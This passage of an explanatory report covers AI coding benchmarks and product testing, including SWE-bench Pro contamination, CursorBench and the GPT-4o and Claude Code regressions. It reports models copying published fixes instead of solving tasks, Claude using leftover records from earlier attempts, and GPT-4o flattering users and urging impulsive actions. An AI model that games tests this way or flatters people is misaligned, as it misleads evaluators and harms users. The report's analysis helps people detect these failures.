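One such reason is that the model found an existing fix. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains its own models, had an AI auditor read 731 attempts at Pro's tasks by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. Cursor did not tell the auditor which attempts had passed. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Cursor then blocked access to the sources of those fixes and reran the benchmark.

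| Model on SWE-bench Pro | Open test | Restricted test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

The 63% figure suggests a larger effect than the fall in the score does. If Opus 4.8 retrieved the solution in 63% of its successes, retrieval accounts for about 55 of its 87 points, but the model lost only 14 points when it couldn't retrieve solutions. So it could apparently have solved about three quarters of the tasks where it retrieved the solution on its own. Some of the fall may also come from losing legitimate internet use, such as reading documentation.

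Retrieval can still change a ranking. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark. Composer 2.5 came ninth in the open test and last in the restricted one. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on either benchmark, and GPT models generally lost less than the newest Claude models.

Subtracting 14 points from every published score for Opus 4.8 would be a mistake. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* gives the model's score on Pro as 69.2%, much closer to Cursor's restricted result than to its open one. Cursor also used an older copy of the test environment, from before SWE-bench's maintainers closed one source of answers, and found that a model's instructions affected how often it tried to retrieve a fix. Independent testers can avoid much of the problem. According to Epoch AI's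 *SWE-bench Verified*, the group runs that benchmark with such sources closed off.

Cursor had a commercial interest in the result. Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code and gives the company's own CursorBench as an example. But Cursor's own model, Composer, had the largest fall on Pro in the study, and Jain writes that the company does not consider its ordinary Pro score reliable. This makes it harder to dismiss the study as an attack on a competitor, although Cursor has less to lose by rejecting the score if it wants customers to look at a different benchmark.

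Programmers look up existing fixes, and an agent that solves a customer's problem by finding a published solution has also done the job well. But every SWE-bench task has a published solution, while most faults in a company's private code do not.

### Did dropping the benchmarks suit OpenAI?

OpenAI announced on July 8, 2026 that it no longer supported Pro, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The next day, OpenAI launched the GPT-5.6 model family (*GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Its best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 64.6% on Pro, compared with 80% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026), in *GPT-5.6*, suggested that this gap might help explain why OpenAI published its criticism when it did.

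Changing benchmarks could also help OpenAI in other organizations' rankings. In mid-June, the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because some models were copying solutions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points in that index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

However, that decision came three weeks before OpenAI's audit, so OpenAI was not alone in finding Pro unreliable. OpenAI also published its poor Pro score in the launch table one day after disowning the benchmark, when it had an excuse to leave the score out. It also had to admit that its February advice was wrong.

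The February decision is harder to explain by self-interest. OpenAI gave up a benchmark on which it had spent a great deal of expert labor, and used its own model as the first example of contamination. It then recommended Pro even though its models were behind on it, which the host of Latent Space called "charitable". Dropping a benchmark that is no longer useful is not unusual. R&D World reports that Anthropic planned to stop publishing scores on GPQA Diamond, the science test, on which its Mythos 5 model had just scored 94.1%.

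The two decisions together look more like candor than manipulation, but OpenAI still chose what to audit and when. A company has more reason to look for faults in a benchmark where it trails than in one where it leads. Readers can't detect this kind of selection from any single audit, even a careful one.

### Audit trails and new tasks

OpenAI's motives would matter less if outsiders could check its judgments. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that the company published its conclusions about both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task. He proposes a rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a leaderboard would also have to publish

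- how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed
- any details that the tests require but the instructions leave out
- what the publisher did to prevent and detect leaked answers
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some are cleaner than others

Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' private benchmarks. He notes that developers already know about the problem. The launch announcements for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 both had footnotes about signs of memorization on SWE-bench tasks, but still featured the scores.

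Fable 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by about 15 points on Pro, or roughly 113 tasks. OpenAI judged 200 to 249 tasks to be broken, so those tasks could account for all of the lead or none of it. With the missing verdicts and each model's results by task, anyone could calculate the two scores on the sound tasks alone.

An audit trail would be expensive because a careful review takes several engineers per task. It could also expose hidden tasks if the publisher described their faults in detail, though OpenAI's audit didn't carry this risk because its tasks were already public. An audit of the tasks alone would miss cases where models retrieved the answers. Finding those requires reading records of what the models did during the test, as Cursor's auditor did.

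Another remedy is to keep writing new tasks. Datacurve wrote the tasks in DeepSWE from scratch and did not add the solutions to the public projects, so the solutions are harder for a model to learn in training or find during a test. But DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, by Epoch AI's count. At a score of 75%, the margin of error from the choice of tasks is about 8 points either way. That is as large as the gap between the highest and lowest of the four DeepSWE scores that developers announced around the start of September.

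New tasks can also change which models appear close in performance. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced an earlier version of the company's coding benchmark and published scores on both versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
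| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Less than 8 points separated the six models on the old version, and more than 21 separate them on the new one. SWE-2 fell from third place to last. Its developer may have tuned it to tasks like the old ones. But the new tasks are also much larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code, and SWE-2 may perform poorly on large changes. To tell these explanations apart, Cognition would have to write new tasks of the old size and difficulty, as Recht and colleagues tried to do with ImageNet.

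## How teams test a product, and what their tests have missed

A team that tests its own product can avoid some of the faults of public benchmarks by keeping the tasks private and running them in the same harness its customers use. It still has to write fair tasks and grade them correctly.

Suppose an online shop has an AI assistant that answers customers' messages and can issue refunds. The assistant must verify a customer's identity before paying anything, may refund up to $100, and must pass larger claims to staff. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, published in January 2026, uses a similar assistant as an example.

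### Collecting the tasks

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, which a team can find in its bug reports and customer complaints. Teams often put off testing because they think they need hundreds of tasks, but a small set is enough at first, since early changes tend to have large effects. If new instructions raise an assistant's successes from 12 of 30 tasks to 24, the team can be fairly sure that the instructions helped. It would need far more tasks to detect an improvement from 88% to 90%.

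Raykar, in *Minimum Viable Benchmark*, suggests an even simpler start. The product and engineering staff sit in one room with a spreadsheet, enter some inputs and the system's outputs, and comment freely on each output in the last column. They don't calculate scores yet, because Raykar thinks a team discovers what to measure by doing this exercise. The shop's staff might notice, for example, that the assistant keeps asking customers for an order number they have already given, and then turn that complaint into a task.

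A task is ready when two experts working separately would agree on whether an attempt passed. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and a customer asks to return a kettle 33 days after ordering it and 29 days after it arrived. One support manager might count from the order and another from the delivery. Until the shop settles the rule, the team can't learn anything about the assistant from a failure on this task. Anthropic also advises writing a sample solution that passes all the graders, to prove that the task can be solved. If a leading model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the task is usually flawed.

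The shop also needs tasks in which the assistant should not give a refund. If every customer in the test deserved one, an assistant that refunded everybody would get a perfect score. The set should include someone who fails the identity check, a claim for $140, and an angry customer who only wants to know where a parcel is. Anthropic learned this while developing web search for its Claude chatbot. A test that only checks whether a model searches when it should can produce a model that searches for almost everything. The team added questions that Claude should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple, and needed many rounds of changes to get the balance right.

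### Choosing and checking the graders

Anthropic recommends using code to grade whatever code can check, AI models to grade qualities such as tone, and people mainly to check the other graders. Its refund example includes checks much like those in the table below. The last column shows one reasonable policy for the shop, based on how much harm each kind of failure would do.

| What the shop grades | Grader | Effect on a release |
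|---|---|---|
| The assistant verified the customer's identity before paying | Code that reads the record of its actions | One failure blocks the release |
| It refunded no more than $100 | Code that reads the amount | One failure blocks the release |
| The refund went through and the ticket is marked as resolved | Code that checks the shop's database | New failures on routine cases block the release |
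| It explained the outcome clearly and in line with the shop's policy | An AI model with written criteria | A false statement of policy blocks the release, but clumsy wording does not |
| It showed sympathy for an annoyed customer | An AI model with written criteria | A person reads the failures and decides |

Anthropic generally prefers to grade what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't anticipate. The identity check is an exception because it offers no protection if it happens after the refund is paid. Partial credit is useful during development because an assistant that verifies the customer and identifies the problem but fails to process the refund is closer to working than one that fails at the start.

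Even if the assistant verified identity in all 300 test attempts, its true failure rate could still be 1%, because at that rate it would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99^300). If the shop pays 500 refunds a day, a 1% failure rate would mean about five unverified payments a day. The shop should therefore also program its payment system to reject any refund that is over the limit or lacks an identity check, whatever the assistant does.

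Before relying on a model grader, the shop has to test it by having experts grade a sample of conversations and comparing the grader's verdicts with theirs. The rate of agreement can be misleading. If the experts accept 90 of 100 replies, a grader that approves everything will agree with them 90% of the time and catch none of the ten bad replies. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, based on a talk by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic, therefore recommends reading the cases where the grader and the experts disagree. These cases often show that the written criteria are vague or that the experts don't agree with one another.

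When a product gets worse, a grader that approves some bad replies shows only part of the decline, just as faulty tests on SWE-bench Pro could shrink the differences between systems' scores. Anthropic suggests using a separate grader for each quality, such as sympathy or clarity, and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to judge. The team should repeat the comparison with experts whenever it switches to a new grading model, because a new model can change the score even when the product hasn't changed.

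### Reading the transcripts

Buleandra tested a new model on data analysis and found that it beat the previous one by nine points. Before sending the result to Anthropic's researchers, he read the transcripts, which record everything the model did. The new model tended to limit the number of rows it requested from the database, which happened to avoid a fault in the harness. After he fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared.

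Faulty tests can also understate a model's ability. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader had rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After the company fixed these problems and used a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

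Some transcripts call for a business decision. In a simulated conversation about booking a flight, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that Anthropic thinks gave the customer a better result, but the grader counted it as a failure. A shop whose assistant found a loophole in the refund rules might prefer to close it, so someone who knows the business has to read the conversation.

Transcripts can also show that an earlier attempt affected a later one when the two should have been independent. In some of Anthropic's tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records left by earlier attempts. The company therefore recommends starting every attempt in a clean environment, while keeping the agent as close as possible to the one customers use.

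### Capability tests and regression tests

The shop should keep the tasks its assistant often fails separate from those it already does well. A capability test contains the hard tasks, such as handling a customer with three orders, one of them partly refunded, who disputes the remaining amount. The pass rate on this test should start low, because if the assistant already passed 38 of 40 tasks, even a much better version could gain only two more. Qodo, a company that makes a code review tool, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests gave the model a single attempt at short tasks. The tests missed the model's gains on longer and more complex work, so Qodo built a new set.

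A regression test contains routine tasks, such as refunding a kettle that arrived broken. Its pass rate should stay near 100%, which makes new failures easy to see. If the assistant normally passes all 200 tasks and fails five after a change, the team can investigate those five conversations. If it normally passed about 160, ordinary variation between runs could hide five new failures. Once the assistant reliably passes a capability task, the team can move that task into the regression test.

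A score of 100% on such a test would be worthless in an advertisement, because the shop chose tasks its assistant already passed and any competitor could do the same. The test is still useful to the shop, which can use it to detect a fall to 97% before customers notice.

### Comparing two versions

Before releasing a change, the shop runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. Some of the difference in scores will be noise. In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) ran one model ten times on 150 math problems with the same prompt and settings, and its score ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 10 differed by at least 3 points, so a team that investigated every 3-point difference would waste a lot of time.

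Comparing the results task by task works better, and it raised no false alarms in Arnob's experiment. The team ignores tasks where both versions got the same result, then checks whether the rest changed mostly in one direction. Suppose the refund assistant's score falls from 85% to 82% on 200 tasks, a net loss of six. The table shows two ways this could happen. The last column assumes that, if the change had no effect, each task whose result changed was equally likely to improve or worsen.

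| Tasks passed before but failed now | Tasks failed before but passed now | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8 | 29% |
| 6 | 0 | 3% |

Six losses and no gains are much stronger evidence of a fault than 14 losses and 8 gains, though the score falls by 3 points in both cases. The team also has to look at which tasks the new version lost. If one of them involved an unverified refund, the shop should not release the new version, regardless of the statistics.

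The same comparison helps a team choose between models. Raykar's team found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much worse than GPT-5 at acceptance testing (checking whether finished software does what its users need). Raykar thinks public scores would not have shown this. When Opus 4.5 came out, the team could immediately run the test and confirm that it was better. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) recommends also comparing cost and consistency.

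### Trying a change on real users

All of these tests run offline, using prepared tasks instead of live customers. In an A/B test, the shop would give the old and new versions to randomly chosen groups of customers and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference probably comes from the change.

A/B tests are slow because small improvements take many users to detect. A common rule of thumb for the number of conversations each version needs is

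n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the current success rate and d is the change the team wants to detect. A test of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a real change of d. If the assistant solves 80% of customers' problems and the team hopes for 82%, n is 16 × 0.16 / 0.0004, or 6,400. The two versions together need 12,800 conversations, which would take almost four weeks at 500 a day.

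Teams would therefore like to skip A/B tests and rely on offline ones. Schultzberg (2026), writing for Spotify in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, says this can work only under strong assumptions that are hard to verify and may not stay true. A company can check how well offline results predicted A/B results for its past changes, but noise in both makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example, the offline test appears to explain 24% of the variation in users' results, while the true figure is 60%.

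The size of that gap is less surprising than it looks. In the standard statistical model,

apparent share = true share × reliability of offline test × reliability of A/B test

where reliability is the fraction of a measurement's variation that is not noise. If both reliabilities were 63%, the apparent share would be 0.60 × 0.63 × 0.63, or 24%. A company that took this figure at face value might throw away a good offline test.

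An A/B test can also mislead when the team measures the wrong outcome. Suppose a new version of the refund assistant sometimes skips the identity check. Both honest customers and impostors get their money faster, so satisfaction rises in the group with the faulty version. If the shop looks only at satisfaction, it will release that version.

After the release, the shop should keep monitoring complaints, total refunds and a sample of conversations, and turn new failures into regression tasks. Monitoring finds problems that no one thought to test for, but only after they have affected customers. Anthropic also warns that user feedback is sparse and skews toward severe problems.

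### Why these tests usually stay private

The best tasks come from real customers' conversations, which contain names, addresses and purchases. Even if the shop removed those details before publishing the test, later models could learn the answers in training, and fraudsters could see how the assistant decides whom to pay.

Outsiders would often have little use for the test anyway, because the right answers depend on one company's rules. The kettle task has a different answer at a shop that accepts returns for 14 days. Gibson and Elmalaha describe a similar case in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*. Airbnb checks content against its price transparency policy before publishing, and they tested models for this job on 10,000 examples. The screening system has to return a score within 200 milliseconds, and blocking legitimate content is a serious error. A model that does well has shown it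 can apply Airbnb's policy at the speed Airbnb needs, but a company with another policy would need to grade the examples again.

Outsiders can't check a private test for faults the way Cursor and Datacurve checked SWE-bench Pro, so the product's users may be the first to notice what the private test missed.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users quickly complained that the updated model flattered them absurdly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI acknowledged that the update also made the model validate doubts,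 fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the tests run on the update, which included offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, as well as safety tests, hands-on trials by experienced staff, and a small A/B test. The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some of the staff felt its behavior was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although the company's rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

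The A/B test shared a weakness with the training because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. The update had added a reward based on these ratings, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test used the ratings as one of its measures of success. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, the training makes the model more agreeable, and the change then counts as an improvement in the test.

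Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. Four employees said that users with the winning version, called HH internally, were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on trials, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem without recording a formal objection. In that case, the people who approved the launch had more warning than OpenAI's account suggests.

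Restoring the previous version, GG, solved only part of the problem. GG dated from late March, and chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing GG with HH could show which one users preferred, but not whether either was too sycophantic. That required a direct test for sycophancy, which was feasible because Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

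OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to give more weight to hands-on trials. It also committed to blocking a launch over issues such as deception or personality problems, even when the A/B results look good.

### Anthropic's server faults in 2025

A product can also get worse even if its model stays the same. On August 5, 2025, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and the share reached 16% on August 31 after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server, and their follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Two other faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese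 characters into English answers or introduced errors into code, and the other sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and performance measures did not capture the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averaging can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a request sent to the wrong server was 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. If 0.8% of requests were affected, the average success rate would fall by 0.16 points, and if 16% were affected, it would fall by 3.2 points. Even the larger fall is within the 3.5-point margin of error for a score of 80% on 500 tasks, but a user whose messages kept going to the wrong server would experience the full 20-point drop.

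Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Anthropic kept those protections and promised better tools for investigating complaints. It also developed more sensitive tests and decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, where they could detect misrouted requests.

### Claude Code's decline in 2026

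In March and April 2026, Claude Code users complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product.

| Change | Internal results before release | What users experienced | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4: less reasoning by default | Slightly worse answers, much shorter waits | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | April 7 |
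| March 26: deletion of old reasoning from conversations idle for over an hour | The code passed human and automated reviews and tests | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | April 10 |
| April 16: an instruction to keep messages short | No decline in several weeks of testing | Lower-quality code | April 20 |

Tests of the lower reasoning setting correctly showed that it gave slightly worse answers, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. The company tried to make the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default it had chosen.

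Anthropic meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle conversation, but a bug deleted it again on every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier decisions, much like GPT-5.6 Sol in ARC Prize's standard harness. A test attempt that starts in a clean environment, as Anthropic's guide recommends, would not reproduce the bug unless it included an idle hour. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard for staff to reproduce, and one hid it in most of their own sessions. Staff took more than a week to find the cause.

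The instruction about short messages limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, unless a task required more detail, 100 words in its final reply. Anthropic did not find the harm until users complained and it ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from Claude Code's instructions one at a time. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. So a suitable test already existed or was quick to build, but the team had not run it before the release.

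None of these changes affected the API, which outside developers use to connect directly to Anthropic's models. A tester who ran a benchmark through the API with a separate harness would have found no decline, even though the product had worsened. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's instructions. It also promised longer trial periods and gradual releases for any change that might make answers worse, and said more of its staff would use exactly the same version as the public.

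OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its Codex coding agent in October 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, writes that neither the team's own use nor its main product measures had shown a decline. The investigators found several smaller problems rather than one large cause: some older hardware performed slightly worse, Codex lost accuracy when it summarized long conversations repeatedly, and a bug affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions made it switch languages in the middle of an answer. Customers had also started using more complicated setups, so some of the complaints may have had nothing to do with a change at OpenAI. User reports can alert a company to a possible problem, but it still needs controlled tests to find the cause.

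### Incentives inside a company

People inside a company also have reasons to prefer some results to others. By April 2025, OpenAI had come to treat the share of users who returned to ChatGPT each day or week as an important measure, and HH did well on it. The company's spokesperson defends the measure by saying that people come back to a product because it is useful. But in research by OpenAI and MIT, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Frequent use is therefore a poor measure of benefit, although the research doesn't show that heavy use harmed these people, since unhappy people may use a chatbot more.

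The same kind of measure can help diagnose a fault. The Codex team used data on which users kept coming back to help identify its weaker hardware. Using such a measure as a target is risky because flattery can raise it, just as good answers can. The pressure on OpenAI continued after the GPT-4o episode. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees in October 2025 that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

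Costs and launch dates can create similar pressure. Less reasoning uses less computing power, so Anthropic had a financial reason to prefer the lower setting. The company gave long waits and customers' usage limits as its reasons, and denies ever intentionally degrading its models. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the problems had "specific technical causes" that the company had documented in full. The instruction about short messages went out on the same day as Opus 4.7. Anthropic's account gives no indication that the launch date cut testing short, but a team preparing a launch is less free to wait for another round of tests.

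The shop would face the same problem if it judged its support managers by how many requests the assistant settled without staff. Every claim over $100 that the assistant correctly passed to a person would count against them. If the managers also decided which test failures mattered, they would have a reason to excuse the ones that raised that number. The shop can reduce this risk by writing its release rules before it sees the results and giving the final decision to someone who isn't judged by the same number.

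## When a company publishes its own product test

Cursor built CursorBench to decide which models and changes were good enough for its coding tool, and its engineers still use the scores to guide their work. Since Cursor described the test publicly in March 2026, the company and the developers whose models it sells have also used the scores in advertisements.

### How CursorBench works

The tasks come from the daily work of Cursor's own engineers. A tool called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request an engineer gave an AI agent. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?*, an analysis of the test, explains that Cursor pairs each request with the change the engineer eventually submitted, cleans up the pairs, and refreshes the set every two or three months. The code is private, which reduces the risk of contamination.

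Cursor deliberately keeps the requests in CursorBench short and vague. One task, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, consists of an error report and the single word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the model has to notice. *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain* (Heloir Yan, 2026) contrasts these requests with SWE-bench Verified, where the descriptions are longer and 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. A model can do well there by following a precise description, while CursorBench also tests whether it can work out what a programmer wants. Other companies have also moved toward shorter prompts. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes prompts a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro.

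An AI agent grades the solutions and can accept one that differs from the engineer's. TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* reports that Cursor looks at correctness, code quality, efficiency and the agent's behavior. The public leaderboard shows only a correctness score and the average cost, output and number of steps per task, so a buyer can't use it to tell which models write the cleanest code.

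Real sessions may not be typical. Cursor Blame starts from code that an engineer kept, so requests that produced no such code may never enter the test. Cursor's engineers build a coding tool. A team that maintains a bank's payroll system has different code and may phrase its requests differently.

### The evidence from Cursor's users

Cursor's March post included a chart that compared benchmark rankings with measurements from live use of the product. According to Heloir Yan, CursorBench's ranking agreed with those measurements more closely than public benchmarks' rankings did. This is evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Most benchmark publishers couldn't produce such evidence because they have no product or users.

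The chart gives Cursor good reason to trust its own test when it chooses models for its tool. It gives others less reason to trust the test, because Cursor supplied both sets of measurements and the models ran inside Cursor's harness. A ranking that matches users' behavior also doesn't prove that the users benefited. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, cited in the same analysis that describes Cursor Blame, 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster when they had actually become 19% slower. A larger follow-up in 2026 found no statistically significant difference in speed. The programmers in the 2025 trial used much older models, but the trial is still a reason not to treat users' impressions as a measure of how much work they get done.

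### Composer 2.5 and the Claude announcements

Cursor used CursorBench to help guide the development of its own models before advertising them with scores from the same test. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists "careful domain benchmarking with CursorBench" among the ways Cursor matched the model's training to its users' work. When the company released Composer 2.5 on May 18, CursorBench scores were central to the launch, as Digital Applied (2026) observed.

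An outside tester, Artificial Analysis, ran the same models on its own index of coding tasks, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports both sets of results.

| | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench, all models at default settings | 63.2% | 61.6% | 59.2% |
| CursorBench, rivals at their highest effort | 63.2% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| Artificial Analysis index, rivals at high effort in their developers' own harnesses | 63 | 67 | 65 |

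Composer came third in both comparisons with rivals at high effort. Artificial Analysis found that Composer beat both rivals when they ran in Cursor's harness or at lower effort, which fits the first row. So the launch claim held up, though Composer leads only under some conditions. Cursor had trained Composer in a simulated copy of its own harness, which helps customers who will use the model in Cursor but may not help anyone else.

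Cursor's claim about price held up too. Its data showed that Opus 4.7 cost nearly ten times as much per request as Composer. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* pointed out that Cursor had an incentive to make Composer look cheap, but Artificial Analysis measured a similar ratio of about nine, with Opus 4.7 at maximum effort costing $4.14 per task and Composer $0.44.

Model developers also advertise with CursorBench scores. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.7 in April 2026 quoted Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying the model had passed 70% on CursorBench, compared with 58% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not write the tasks or run the test, so the figure is more credible than a self-reported score, but Anthropic did choose which customers to quote. By the time Composer launched a month later, Opus 4.7's score had fallen to 64.8% at its highest setting, presumably because Cursor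 had added new kinds of tasks.

Anthropic later published a customer story about Claude Fable 5's 72.9% score on CursorBench, calling Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major model alongside its own. But Cursor had mixed interests, since it earned money by selling access to Claude and also competed with Claude Code.

### SpaceX, Grok and the current results

Cursor runs CursorBench and belongs to SpaceX, which sells one of the models on the benchmark. In April 2026 SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. By September it controlled both Cursor and Grok, according to the market research firm IDC (2026). Cursor has since announced that its product is now called Grok Build.

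The two had begun training models together before then, which led to the kind of leak that private tasks are supposed to prevent. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says in a footnote that an earlier copy of Cursor's code accidentally entered the training data. Cursor left CursorBench out of the launch and removed the code from the data for future models, but it still listed Grok 4.5 on its leaderboard, with an asterisk and a warning that the size of the advantage was unclear.

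Other tests give a rough idea of that advantage. On version 3.2 of CursorBench, Grok 4.5 scored 66.7%, about four points above Claude Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Pro it was four and a half points below Opus 4.8, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*. The swing of about nine points may come partly from contamination and partly from Grok's training on Cursor users' sessions, which would be a real advantage to Cursor's customers. Nobody can tell from the published scores how much each factor contributed.

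By December 1, Cursor had reached version 4.1 of the test. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and reasoning effort | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 65.4% | $10.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 61.3% | $48.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58.1% | $11.88 |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 48.6% | $10.19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | 48.4% | $1.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 40.9% | $7.60 |

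The leaderboard doesn't make SpaceX's Grok look especially good. Grok 4.7 ranks 22nd out of 53 combinations of model and effort, and Haiku 5.5 does about as well for a ninth of the price. The advertising is more selective. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gives the 48.6% score without any rival's score on the same version of the test, although it does include a comparison on version 4.0, where Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead.

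GPT-5.6 Sol is the only OpenAI model on the leaderboard, even though GPT-6 Astra came out in September. IDC describes a dispute between OpenAI and Cursor over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Nobody has accused Cursor of misusing OpenAI's models, but OpenAI has reason to worry about giving its models to a company whose owner trains competing ones. If the dispute explains why the newer models are missing, Cursor's change of ownership has already made the leaderboard less useful.

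### What publication adds and what it costs

CursorBench gives buyers scores on work that is closer to their own than the tasks in most public benchmarks, along with the price of each result. Programmers who already use Cursor have little reason to ignore it. For anyone else, the main difficulty is that outsiders can't rerun the test. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), which tracks the scores, labels them "not independently reproducible".

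Readers also can't estimate the margin of error, because Cursor's leaderboard doesn't include the number of tasks. Cursor does warn that small differences may not be meaningful. At a score of 60%, the margin would be about 4 points either way with 500 tasks and almost 10 points with 100, so Gemini 4 Neon's four-point lead over Fable 5.2 could be real or due to chance.

Cursor's revisions to its test make it harder for developers to tune a model to particular tasks, but they also prevent direct comparisons between versions. Version 4.0 introduced longer problems, and Cursor's results were much lower than on version 3.2.

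| Model and reasoning effort | Version 3.2 | Version 4.0 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, max | 70.0% | 46.6% | 23.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 67.2% | 41.7% | 25.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 56.9% | 30.8% | 26.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 56.8% | 29.4% | 27.4 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 56.1% | 27.7% | 28.4 points |

Cursor had used the benchmark to guide Composer's training. If Cursor had tuned Composer to the old tasks, its score should have fallen much more than those of models that started from similar scores. It fell only one point more than GPT-5.6 Luna's. This is evidence against narrow tuning, but it doesn't rule out tuning to the general style of Cursor's code, which would have helped Composer on the new tasks too.

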